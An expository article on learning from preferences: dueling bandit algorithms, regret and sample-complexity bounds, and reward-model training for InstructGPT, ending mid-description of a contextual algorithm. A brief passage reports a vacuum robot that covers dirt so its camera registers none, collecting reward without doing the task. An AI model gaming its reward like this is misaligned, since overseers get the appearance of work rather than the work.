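# Learning policies from pairwise and trajectory preferences with provable guarantees: dueling bandits and offline preference-based reinforcement learning

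## How an agent can learn from comparisons instead of scores

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns to collect as much numeric reward as it can. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent receives no numeric reward and has to learn what to do from judgements that one option, or one whole course of action, is better than another. Theorists have studied versions of this problem since the late 2000s, and developers now train language models on human comparisons of replies.

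In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips without a hand-written reward function. A person watched pairs of video clips, each clip one to two seconds long, and chose the better-looking clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted those choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to score well on it. The person kept comparing new clips during training. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

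*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties with specifying a reward by hand. First, an agent can collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these purposes conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem, require an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary large penalty instead. Fourth, when several objectives compete, the designer may not know the right trade-off.

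Christiano and colleagues found that people can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is the main reason to use comparisons. The evidence that algorithms also learn better from them is mixed. In tests where a program answered from the true reward in place of a person, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the clips' total rewards on robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

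### Trajectories, policies and returns

Theorists model the robot's world as an episodic Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state (for Hopper, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action (the forces it applies). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The episode ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon. The sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is called a trajectory. The clips in the backflip experiment were short pieces of trajectories, but most of the theory is about comparisons between whole trajectories.

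A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is Markov if those probabilities depend only on the current state. The return r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, usually the sum of the rewards at each step. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also allows rewards for a whole trajectory that can't be split into steps. The best policy may then need to remember earlier steps. For example, if the judge dislikes seeing the same trick twice, the agent has to know whether it has already done it.

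Running a policy repeatedly gives different trajectories, since both the policy and the environment involve chance. The expected return J(π) is the average of r(τ) over these trajectories. The agent tries to find a policy with high J under the true reward function r\*, which it never observes.

### A comparison as a biased coin flip

Suppose a judge sees trajectories A and B. The standard assumption is that the judge's answer is a coin flip whose bias depends on the difference in return:

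P(judge prefers B) = Φ(r\*(B) − r\*(A)).

The link function Φ is increasing and turns a difference in reward into a probability. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, require it to rise from 0 to 1 and to satisfy Φ(x) = 1 − Φ(−x). Because of this symmetry, it doesn't matter which trajectory is labeled A, and two equally good trajectories each win half the time.

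The usual choice is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often one player beats another from the difference in their points.

| Gap in return | Probability that the judge prefers the better trajectory | 1 / slope of the sigmoid at that gap |
|---|---|---|
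| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

Where the sigmoid is flat, a large change in the reward gap hardly changes the preference probability. To tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6, the learner has to distinguish a 99.3% preference from a 99.8% one, which takes many comparisons. Theorists write κ for the largest value that the inverse slope, shown in the right-hand column, can take in a given problem. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) notes that rewards between −5 and 5 are enough to push κ above 22,000.

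Some of the methods that Wirth and colleagues survey use a different link function, the cumulative normal curve, which has much the same shape. Christiano and colleagues kept the sigmoid but assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. This caps the probability at 95%, however large the gap. How closely real judges follow any such curve is an empirical question.

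### Only differences can be learned

Adding the same constant c to every return doesn't change the preference probabilities, because the difference between any two returns stays the same: (r(B) + c) − (r(A) + c) = r(B) − r(A). Returns of 2 and 3 therefore give the same probabilities as returns of 102 and 103, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

The constant doesn't affect the choice of policy, because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Practitioners fix it by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shifts the learned reward so that replies written by people average zero. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the parameters of the reward function to sum to zero. If judges only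 compare replies to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant.

The missing constant does matter when the learner estimates its uncertainty. Comparisons can determine the difference between two trajectories' returns without determining either return. Zhan and colleagues therefore measure each policy's estimated reward relative to a reference distribution, a fixed collection of trajectories that serves as the zero point.

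Comparisons do reveal the scale of the returns. Doubling all returns turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the probability that the judge prefers the higher-return trajectory from 73% to 88%, and this change is visible in the data. This is possible because the judge is inconsistent. A judge who always chose the trajectory with the higher return would directly reveal only the order of the returns, not the distances between them.

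### One choice, a choice in context, or a whole trajectory

The simplest version has no states. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two arms and learns only which one won. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) sets out this problem for a finite number K of arms.

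A contextual bandit adds a situation, such as a user's question, that the agent sees before it chooses. The choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. Zhu and colleagues treat the contextual bandit as a Markov decision process with a horizon of 1, which lets them prove results for single choices and then extend those results to longer horizons.

With a longer horizon, early actions change later states, and the designer must choose what the judge compares. Wirth and colleagues distinguish comparisons of actions, states and trajectories. Comparing two actions in the middle of a task is demanding because the judge has to foresee where each would lead. Comparing finished trajectories is easiest for the judge, who can look at the outcome, but the algorithm then has to find out which of the many steps led to the preference. Treating each complete policy as an arm of a dueling bandit avoids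 this problem. However, Wirth and colleagues observe that every new pair of policies then needs new comparisons, because the old ones cannot be reused.

All of these problems come in an online and an offline form. In the online form, the agent chooses what to ask next based on earlier answers. For example, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves guarantees for an agent that selects the most informative pairs of whole trajectories in batches, so that several judges can compare them at once. In the offline form, the agent has a fixed dataset of n records, each containing two trajectories and the judge's answer, and cannot ask for more comparisons. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so the offline form is often the realistic one.

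Learning from comparisons collected in advance is also riskier than collecting them throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. They explain that the agent's behaviour changed during training, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. The agent could still practise in the game, and only the comparisons were fixed. It also treated its learned reward as correct, whereas the offline theory relies on pessimism, which means judging a policy by the least favourable reward that still fits the data. The failure is therefore evidence against naive offline learning, but not against offline learning in general.

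### Regret, suboptimality and sample complexity

Regret is the total loss an online learner incurs over all rounds as it learns. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give two definitions. Average regret is the gap between the best arm's reward and the mean reward of the two arms compared, while weak regret uses only the better of the two. If the best arm has reward 1 and the agent compares arms with rewards 0.8 and 0.4, the average regret for that round is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the weak regret is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Yue and Joachims define regret using probabilities instead of rewards, so in a search engine it reflects the share of users who would have preferred the best ranking to the ones they saw.

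A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000. The average regret per round then falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and continues towards zero.

An offline learner makes no choices during learning, so only its final policy matters. That policy's suboptimality is J(target policy) − J(learned policy), where the target is often, but not always, the best possible policy. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons or trajectories needed to bring suboptimality below a chosen level ε.

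Many of the guarantees in this field have roughly this form:

suboptimality ≤ √(C · d / n).

With high probability, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the target policy's by at most √(C · d / n), where n is the number of comparisons. The quantity d measures how rich a set of reward functions the learner considers; if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, d is the number of weights. C captures the other sources of difficulty, chiefly how poorly the data cover what the target policy would do and how flat the link function becomes. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most ε therefore takes C · d / ε² comparisons, so halving ε requires four times as much data. As an illustration, if C = 4 and d = 100, a bound of 0.1 requires 40,000 comparisons and a bound of 0.05 requires 160,000.

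For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Zhu and colleagues show that no method can beat the rate √(d/n) on every problem by more than a constant factor, so the square root is not just an artefact of the proofs. The constant C in the sample complexity that Zhan and colleagues derive is more suspect. It contains κ², which under the Bradley–Terry model is about 26 if returns lie between 0 and 1, and about 485 million if they lie between 0 and 10. Such a formula describes how the need for data grows, and under which assumptions, but it is unsuitable for deciding how many judges to hire. Some of the factor may also come from the method of proof. For online bandits, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a regret bound in which κ appears only in a lower-order term, and conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as directly observed rewards.

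### From search engines to language models

The dueling bandit problem came from web search. A search company wants to know which of two ranking methods serves its users better, but clicks are a poor absolute measure because people click on whatever is near the top. Earlier experiments had shown that merging the two rankings into one list can show which ranking's results get more clicks. Yue and Joachims turned this into a learning problem, in which an algorithm must find a nearly optimal ranking method from these comparisons alone, without showing users clearly bad results.

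Research on sequential tasks developed over the same period. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz et al. (2012) proposed a formal framework and tried it on two case studies. By 2017, there were enough methods for Wirth and colleagues to survey. Much of the early work used small problems or hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues used the approach to train deep neural networks, with judges seeing less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

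Language models followed. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict them by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model.
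3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to score highly on the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the model that step 1 had produced.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues describe their environment as a bandit. A prompt arrives, the model replies, the reward model gives the finished reply one score, and the episode ends. The prompt is the context and the entire reply is a single action, although the model writes it one word fragment at a time and each fragment could be treated as an action. Zhu and colleagues adopt this framing, which is why results about contextual bandits apply to language models.

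The pipeline also resembles the offline setting. Developers can repeat steps 2 and 3 with new comparisons, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models trained only by imitation. In step 3, the reward model therefore had to score replies from a policy that had contributed little to its training data.

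## Finding the best option by pairwise comparison (dueling bandits)

In a dueling bandit problem, the agent starts with no data and chooses every comparison itself, so the theory is about how quickly it can find the best of its K arms and how much regret it accumulates while searching.

A table of win probabilities, hidden from the agent, defines the problem. The entry p_ij is the probability that arm i beats arm j. One of the two must win, so p_ji = 1 − p_ij, and p_ii = 1/2. In each round, the agent picks arms i and j, which may be the same arm, and receives one bit, which is 1 if i wins and 0 if j wins.

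If a link function turned differences in reward into probabilities, K rewards would determine the whole table. Dueling bandits don't require this assumption, so their K(K − 1)/2 probabilities may be unrelated. With 64 arms, there can be 2,016 separate probabilities, whereas an ordinary bandit would have 64 average rewards. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) write in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* that the main difficulty is having K − 1 possible opponents against which to test each arm. If the agent tests every pair until it is confident which arm is better, its regret grows like K² log T, where T is the number of rounds. Much of the research has tried to reduce the K² factor to K.

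### What counts as the best arm

Without rewards, there are three common ways to define the best arm. A Condorcet winner beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. A Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is the probability of beating another arm chosen uniformly at random. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other arms, regardless of margin.

These definitions can disagree. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99:

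| Arm | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Arms beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | 0.25 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, and so also the Copeland winner, but B has a much higher Borda score because it nearly always beats C. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, prefer the Condorcet winner because users choosing between A and B would favor A, which makes the two arms' results against C irrelevant. The Borda score also depends on which other arms are available. If the designer drops C, B's score falls from 0.74 to 0.49 and A becomes the Borda winner. However, A's advantage over B is so small that almost half the users would choose B.

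This disagreement can't arise if every probability comes from a single reward through an increasing link function. The arm with the highest reward then does at least as well against each opponent as any other arm does, so it wins by all three definitions. In the example, A beats B, so A would have to beat C at least 99% of the time.

Another weakness of the Condorcet winner is that it may not exist. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no arm beats all the others. Zoghi and colleagues looked for Condorcet winners in sets of K methods drawn from 64 simple ranking methods for web search. For every K up to 64, more than 97% of the possible sets had one, but the chance that a set could be put in a consistent order from best to worst fell rapidly as K grew, because many sets contained cycles below the winner. However, *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) describes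 realistic ranking problems in which the chance of having a Condorcet winner drops quickly as the number of arms grows. Borda and Copeland winners always exist, although several arms may tie. The von Neumann winner, a random mixture of arms that matters when preferences form cycles, also always exists.

### Strong and weak regret

Let Δ_i be the Condorcet winner's probability of beating arm i, minus 1/2. For a round that compares i and j, the average regret, which most papers on dueling bandits call strong regret, is (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2, and the weak regret is the smaller of Δ_i and Δ_j. In the example, comparing A with B gives a strong regret of 0.005 and a weak regret of zero, because the winner, A, is one of the two arms.

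*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) explains when each measure fits. Weak regret suits a food delivery app that suggests two restaurants, because the customer is satisfied if either one is their favourite. Strong regret suits a search engine that merges two rankings into one list, because a poor ranking makes the merged list worse even if the other is good.

The choice between strong and weak regret makes a large difference to what an agent can achieve. Strong regret is zero only when the agent compares the best arm with itself, which gives no information, so every informative comparison adds regret. Under weak regret, the agent can keep the best arm in one slot and test other arms in the second without adding regret.

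Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, takes advantage of this. It records each arm's wins minus its losses and always compares the two arms with the highest totals, with ties going to the arms from the previous duel. The leader therefore faces one challenger after another. Each time it beats them all, its lead grows, and later challengers need more lucky wins to displace it. The probability that the best arm is not in the lead shrinks geometrically with each pass through the arms, so the expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent continues.

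That limit can still be high. Chen and Frazier count a regret of 1 for every round that doesn't include the best arm. For three arms with win probabilities as close to 1/2 as 0.51, their general bound is about 580,000 such rounds. Most other results in this field are about strong regret.

### Relative upper confidence bound, step by step

Zoghi and colleagues designed relative upper confidence bound, or RUCB, for any problem with a Condorcet winner. The algorithm applies a standard idea from ordinary bandits: treat each uncertain quantity as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. The agent records w_ij, the number of times arm i has beaten arm j, and n_ij, the number of times it has compared them. In round t, it takes four steps:

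1. For each pair, it computes an optimistic win probability, u_ij = w_ij/n_ij + √(α ln t / n_ij). The first term is i's share of the wins so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The constant α must be above 1/2. Pairs that the agent has never compared get a value above 1, and u_ii is fixed at 1/2.
2. It picks a champion c, which can be any arm whose optimistic probability is at least 1/2 against every opponent. Such an arm could still be the Condorcet winner. If no arm qualifies, the agent picks one at random.
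3. It picks as challenger the arm d with the highest optimistic probability of beating c.
4. It compares c with d and updates the counts.

Suppose α = 0.51, t = 1,000, and arm i has won 40 of 100 duels against j. The bonus is about 0.19, so u_ij is 0.59 and i is still a possible champion. If i had instead won 160 of 400 duels, the bonus would be 0.09 and u_ij would be 0.49, which rules i out. But if the agent never repeats the comparison, the growth of ln t raises the bonus to 0.13 and u_ij to 0.53 by round 1,000,000, and i becomes a possible champion again. The agent therefore has to keep rechecking arms it has ruled out, which produces the logarithm in the regret.

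The challenger step prevents the agent from settling on an arm too early. An arm can be its own challenger only if no other arm has an optimistic probability above 1/2 of beating it. At that point the champion is, with high probability, the Condorcet winner, and comparing the Condorcet winner with itself adds no regret.

Bad comparisons are rare because each one requires a wide confidence range, and a pair's range narrows as the pair is compared more often. Suppose the confidence ranges are correct and the agent picks i, which is not the Condorcet winner, as champion and j as challenger. Since i qualified as champion, u_ij is at least 1/2. Since the agent chose j over the Condorcet winner as challenger, u_ji is at least the winner's probability of beating i, which is 1/2 + Δ_i. The plausible range for p_ij therefore runs from at most 1/2 − Δ_i to at least 1/2, so its width is at least Δ_i.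 But that width is 2√(α ln t / n_ij), which falls below Δ_i once n_ij exceeds 4α ln t / Δ_i². The agent then cannot repeat this comparison until ln t has grown enough to widen the range again. With α = 0.51 and a million rounds, the limit is about 2,800 comparisons for a margin of 0.1 and 280,000 for a margin of 0.01.

Adding up these limits over all pairs gives a regret bound of order K² log T, which Zoghi and colleagues proved in 2013. Komiyama and colleagues note that a 2014 version of the algorithm added a randomised step and reduced the bound to order K log T.

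Even the first version was an advance, because it assumed only that a Condorcet winner exists. An earlier algorithm, Beat the Mean, assumed a relaxed form of transitivity, in which a number γ measures how badly the arms violate the strict form. Its regret bound includes a factor of γ⁷. In Zoghi and colleagues' problem with 64 ranking methods, γ was 47.3, so this factor multiplies the bound by about 500 billion. In simulations with 16, 32 and 64 ranking methods, RUCB eventually had 5 to 10 times less regret than the best earlier method, Condorcet SAVAGE, and found the best arm more reliably in roughly a fifth of the time.

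### How much regret is unavoidable

No algorithm can do better than logarithmic strong regret on every problem. If an agent plans to ignore an arm for most of T rounds, it needs to be almost certain that the arm is not the best one, because a mistake would cost it in nearly every round. Komiyama and colleagues worked out how much evidence this takes. To rule out arm i by comparing it with an arm j that beats it, the agent needs about ln T / d(p_ij, 1/2) comparisons. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

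d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how much evidence one comparison gives, on average, that the true probability is p and not q. Each comparison costs (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2. The cheapest way to rule out i is to use the opponent that gives the most evidence for its cost, and the total regret for large T is at least

ln T · Σ_i min_j (Δ_i + Δ_j) / (2 d(p_ij, 1/2)),

where the sum runs over all arms except the Condorcet winner and the minimum over the arms that beat i. This holds for every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all problems with a Condorcet winner.

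If the opponent is the Condorcet winner and the margin is small, each term is close to 1/(4Δ_i). Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed, but each comparison adds half as much regret, so the total regret doubles. With K arms and similar margins, the bound grows like K log T / Δ.

The best opponent for ruling out an option isn't always the Condorcet winner. In the example with A, B and C, ruling out C over a million rounds takes about 69,000 comparisons with A, because A's 51% win rate against C is hard to tell from 50%. It takes about 22 comparisons with B, which beats C 99% of the time. Each comparison with B adds twice as much regret, but the total regret is still about 1,600 times lower. The agent can only rule out B by comparing it with A, because no other option beats B.

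Komiyama and colleagues also designed an algorithm, relative minimum empirical divergence (RMED), that keeps testing an arm only while it still has a reasonable chance, given the data, of being the Condorcet winner. One version, which also estimates the best opponent for each arm (the one that rules it out with the least regret), was the first algorithm to match the lower bound including the constant factor. In practice, looking for a better opponent than the Condorcet winner made little difference. For six ranking methods from a search engine for scientific papers, the Condorcet winner was the best opponent for every arm, and in a problem with 16 ranking methods, the choice of opponent changed the regret by less than 1.2% on average.

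These results describe what happens as T becomes very large. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) point out that RMED's bound also has large terms that don't depend on T but grow with K² and the inverse square of the smallest margin. RUCB's bound has similar terms. With many arms or small margins, these terms can outweigh the logarithmic part for many rounds.

### Two bandit learners playing each other

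A different approach reuses algorithms for ordinary bandits. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) proposed Sparring, in which two ordinary bandit learners each pick one arm for the duel. The learner whose arm wins receives a reward of 1, the other receives 0, and each updates as if it had pulled its arm in an ordinary bandit problem. Sparring did better than the alternatives in their experiments, but they only conjectured a regret bound and did not prove it.

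Saha and Gaillard showed that the regret of the duel is exactly the average of the two learners' own regrets. Suppose that in some round the left learner picks x and the right learner picks y, and compare both with a fixed arm k:

- The left learner's expected reward is P(x beats y). If it had picked k instead, it would have been P(k beats y).
- The right learner's expected reward is P(y beats x). If it had picked k instead, it would have been P(k beats x).

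The actual rewards add up to 1, since one of the two must win. The learners' combined regret is therefore P(k beats y) + P(k beats x) − 1, which is the margin by which k beats y plus the margin by which k beats x. Half of this is the strong regret of the round, so if both learners have low regret, the duels do too.

Each learner's rewards depend on what its opponent picks. As the opponent improves, an arm that used to win half its duels may start to lose most of them. Many bandit algorithms assume each arm's average reward stays fixed, so their guarantees don't apply here. Ailon and colleagues' other reductions avoided this problem by using additional structure, and their theory assumed that each arm has a hidden utility.

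Algorithms for adversarial bandits, where rewards may change arbitrarily, work here, but their regret normally grows like √(KT) instead of log T. Saha and Gaillard therefore used an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin whose regret grows logarithmically when the problem is well behaved and like √(KT) otherwise. Its analysis holds even if each learner's rewards shift, as long as the total regret equals the number of times the learners pick each bad arm, multiplied by a fixed margin. The duel meets this condition when there is a Condorcet winner and the win probabilities are fixed.

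The same algorithm has two regret bounds. For any sequence of win probabilities, expected regret against the best fixed arm is at most 4√(KT) + 1. With a Condorcet winner and fixed probabilities, expected regret is at most the sum of (4 ln T + 12)/Δ_i over the other arms, plus smaller terms. For ten arms with margins of 0.1, increasing T from one million to 100 million raises the first bound from about 12,600 to 126,500 and the second from about 6,100 to 7,800. This was the first algorithm for general problems with a Condorcet winner whose regret bound matched the order of the lower bound without a K² term or a division by the square of the smallest margin.

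The method also tolerates some false answers. If an adversary alters the outcomes of some duels, the bound increases by only twice the total corruption. In simulations with ten arms, the algorithm generally had the lowest regret of the five that Saha and Gaillard tested, including when 20% or 40% of the answers were flipped.

### When no arm beats all the others

RUCB can fail badly without a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues (2015) found that its regret grew in proportion to T in a problem with five ranking methods and no such winner, meaning it kept choosing inferior arms.

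They therefore measured regret against the Copeland winner and proposed two algorithms. Copeland Confidence Bound resembles RUCB, but it chooses as champion an arm that could still have the highest Copeland score. The agent can rule out an arm without comparing it with all the others. For example, if the Copeland winner loses to two arms, finding three arms that beat another arm is enough to rule that arm out. The algorithm keeps a short list of strong opponents for each arm and concentrates on them. Its regret is of order K² + K log T for fixed margins, provided that no two arms are exactly tied and that there are few Copeland winners, each with few losses. Earlier methods that didn't assume a Condorcet winner had regret of order K² log T.

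The remaining K² term can dominate in practice. Bing ran about 200 experiments at a time, and Zoghi and colleagues calculate that with that many arms, K log T would not become significant next to K² even if T were the age of the universe in nanoseconds.

Their other algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, removes this term and has regret of order K log K log T under similar conditions. It draws a random opponent for an arm, repeats the duel until the better of the two is clear, and gives the arm a reward of 1 if it is better and 0 if it is not. The average reward is the share of opponents that the arm beats, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can search for the arm with the highest average. However, the method may use many duels to decide which of two mediocre, evenly matched arms is better. It did much better than Copeland Confidence Bound in a test with 500 arms, but worse in the problem with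 five arms.

### Why Borda regret grows faster

Preferences may also change over time, as when people want different films in the evening than in the morning. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) let an adversary choose a new table of win probabilities for every round. Requiring one arm to beat all the others in every round would restrict how preferences could change, so they measured regret against the arm with the highest total Borda score. The regret in each round is that arm's score minus the average score of the two arms in the duel.

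With K arms and T rounds, the best achievable regret provably grows like K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. An ordinary adversarial bandit has regret of order √(KT). For ten arms and a million rounds, these formulas give about 21,500 and 3,200.

The reason is that the agent may have to play arms it already knows to be bad. Saha and colleagues' lower bound divides the arms into a good half and a bad half. A good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except for one slightly better arm, which does so with probability 0.9 + ε. Arms from the same half are evenly matched, so duels between good arms can't be used to identify the best one. The agent has to match good arms with bad ones, and since good arms have a Borda score of about 0.7 and bad arms 0.3, each of these duels adds about 0.2 to the regret.

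Finding the special arm takes about K/ε² such duels and adds about K/ε² to the regret. An agent that doesn't find the arm loses about ε in every round, or εT in total. The problem is hardest when these two amounts are equal, which happens when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3) and makes each about K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, testing a nearly optimal arm adds only ε regret per round, so the search adds K/ε. The two amounts are then equal at ε = √(K/T), and the regret is √(KT).

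The table in this argument never changes, so the faster growth comes from the Borda score, not the adversary. Saha and Gaillard could get √(KT) for changing preferences because they measure how often a fixed arm would beat the arms the agent actually picks, and the agent's own duels provide that information. The Borda score also depends on opponents that a good agent would avoid.

Zoghi and colleagues argued in 2013 that the Borda winner needs no special method, since the agent can test each arm against random opponents and treat the results as ordinary rewards. This finds the Borda winner, but the random opponents add a lot to strong regret. They add nothing to weak regret, which counts only the better arm in each comparison. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, accordingly proved a bound of order √(KT log K) for weak Borda regret.

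### How many duels it takes to name the winner

Sometimes the losses during learning don't matter, and the agent only has to name the Condorcet winner with an error probability of at most δ. The relevant quantity is then the number of duels. The standard estimate, which an algorithm by Maiti and colleagues achieved in 2024, is

ln(1/δ) · Σ_i 1/Δ_i²,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. It is the cost of checking that the winner beats each of the other arms. For the six scientific-paper ranking methods, the best of which beats the others between 54% and 61% of the time, an error probability of 5% gives about 4,800 duels before those factors.

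Saad, Thuot and Verzelen's *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (March 2026) showed when this estimate is right and how far off it can be. It is right if the Condorcet winner is the strongest opponent of every other arm. This is always true under the Bradley–Terry model, so an agent whose judge follows that model can't do substantially better. In other problems, the agent can also identify the winner by elimination. If it knows that a Condorcet winner exists and has found that every arm but one loses to some opponent, the remaining arm must be the winner, even if the agent has never confirmed that this arm beats any other.

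Suppose that s_i arms beat arm i by a margin of at least m_i. To eliminate arm i, the agent first has to find one of these arms, which means trying about K/s_i opponents, and then confirm with enough confidence that it beats arm i. Over all the losing arms, the search takes about Σ K/(s_i m_i²) comparisons, plus K ln(1/δ)/(s_i m_i²) for the most difficult arm, and the confirmation takes about ln(1/δ) · Σ 1/m_i². Searching for stronger opponents takes longer, but confirmation then needs fewer comparisons. Saad and colleagues' algorithm finds the best balance without knowing the margins in advance, and uses direct checking instead if that takes fewer comparisons.

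Elimination can require far fewer duels than direct checking. Suppose that one of 100 arms beats each of the others with probability 0.51, while each of the other 99 loses to 49 of its rivals with probability 0.9. For an error probability of 5%, the formulas give about 3 million duels for direct checking and about 3,000 for elimination. The true numbers would be higher because both formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors, including a sixth power of a logarithm in the new bound.

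In each round, the algorithm searches for a strong opponent for each remaining arm, estimates how the arm fares against the other remaining arms, and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If it can't certify a winner at the end, it doubles its budget and starts again. Saad and colleagues also proved that no reliable algorithm can avoid the duels needed for the search on every table. For any such algorithm and any table without ties, there is a second table, with the same Condorcet winner and the same relevant margins, where the strong opponents are hard for that algorithm to find. On this second table, the algorithm has at least a δ chance of needing as many duels as search and confirmation require together, up to a logarithmic factor.

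In simulations with 64 arms, their algorithm needed fewer duels than Maiti and colleagues' method. An older method that searches for strong opponents and then verifies them was sometimes competitive at that size, but the number of duels it needed grew much faster as the number of arms increased from 100 to 900.

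## Comparing whole trajectories while interacting with the environment

Most dueling bandit algorithms keep separate statistics for each pair of arms, so they need more duels as the number of arms grows. This makes them impractical when each arm is a complete policy. A deterministic Markov policy specifies one action for each state at each step, so with 10 states, two actions and a horizon of 10, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 10³⁰.

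In each duel, the agent runs two policies once each, and the judge compares the resulting trajectories. Another difficulty is that, because outcomes are random, the policy that wins more duels may not be the better one. Suppose policy A always earns a return of 1, while policy B earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. B's expected return is twice A's, but under the Bradley–Terry model B wins only about 42% of their duels. An agent that treated policies as arms and looked for a Condorcet winner would choose A.

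Each duel also gives only one bit of feedback on two sequences of H decisions. Working out which of these decisions led to the judge's answer is the credit assignment problem.

Theorists deal with these difficulties by assuming that the returns of different trajectories are related, so that comparing one pair also gives information about other pairs. The simplest assumption is that the return is a weighted sum of known features.

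### Contextual dueling bandits

*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) studied this assumption for single choices. In each round, the agent sees K options, such as products in a shop, and picks two for a user to compare. Each option has a list x of d known features and a reward x·θ\*, where θ\* is a list of unknown weights. The options can change from round to round, so regret compares the two chosen options with the best one available in that round.

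Saha points out that if the agent treated each pair as one arm of an ordinary bandit, with a reward of 1 whenever the first option wins, it would learn to match the best option with the worst, because that pair has the highest win probability. Its regret would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, measures how uncertain the agent is about the reward gap between options x and y by

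u(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − y)),

where V is the sum of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over all past duels. The uncertainty is small if earlier duels involved options that differed in the same way. Suppose the agent has held 100 duels between products that differed by one unit in price alone, and four between products that differed by one unit in weight alone. For a new pair, u is 0.1 if the products differ by one unit in price and 0.5 if they differ by one unit in weight.

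After some random duels at the start, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the weights θ\* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable.
2. It shortlists every option that could still be the best. An option qualifies if its estimated advantage over each rival, plus a multiple of u, is positive.
3. It holds a duel between the two shortlisted options with the highest u.

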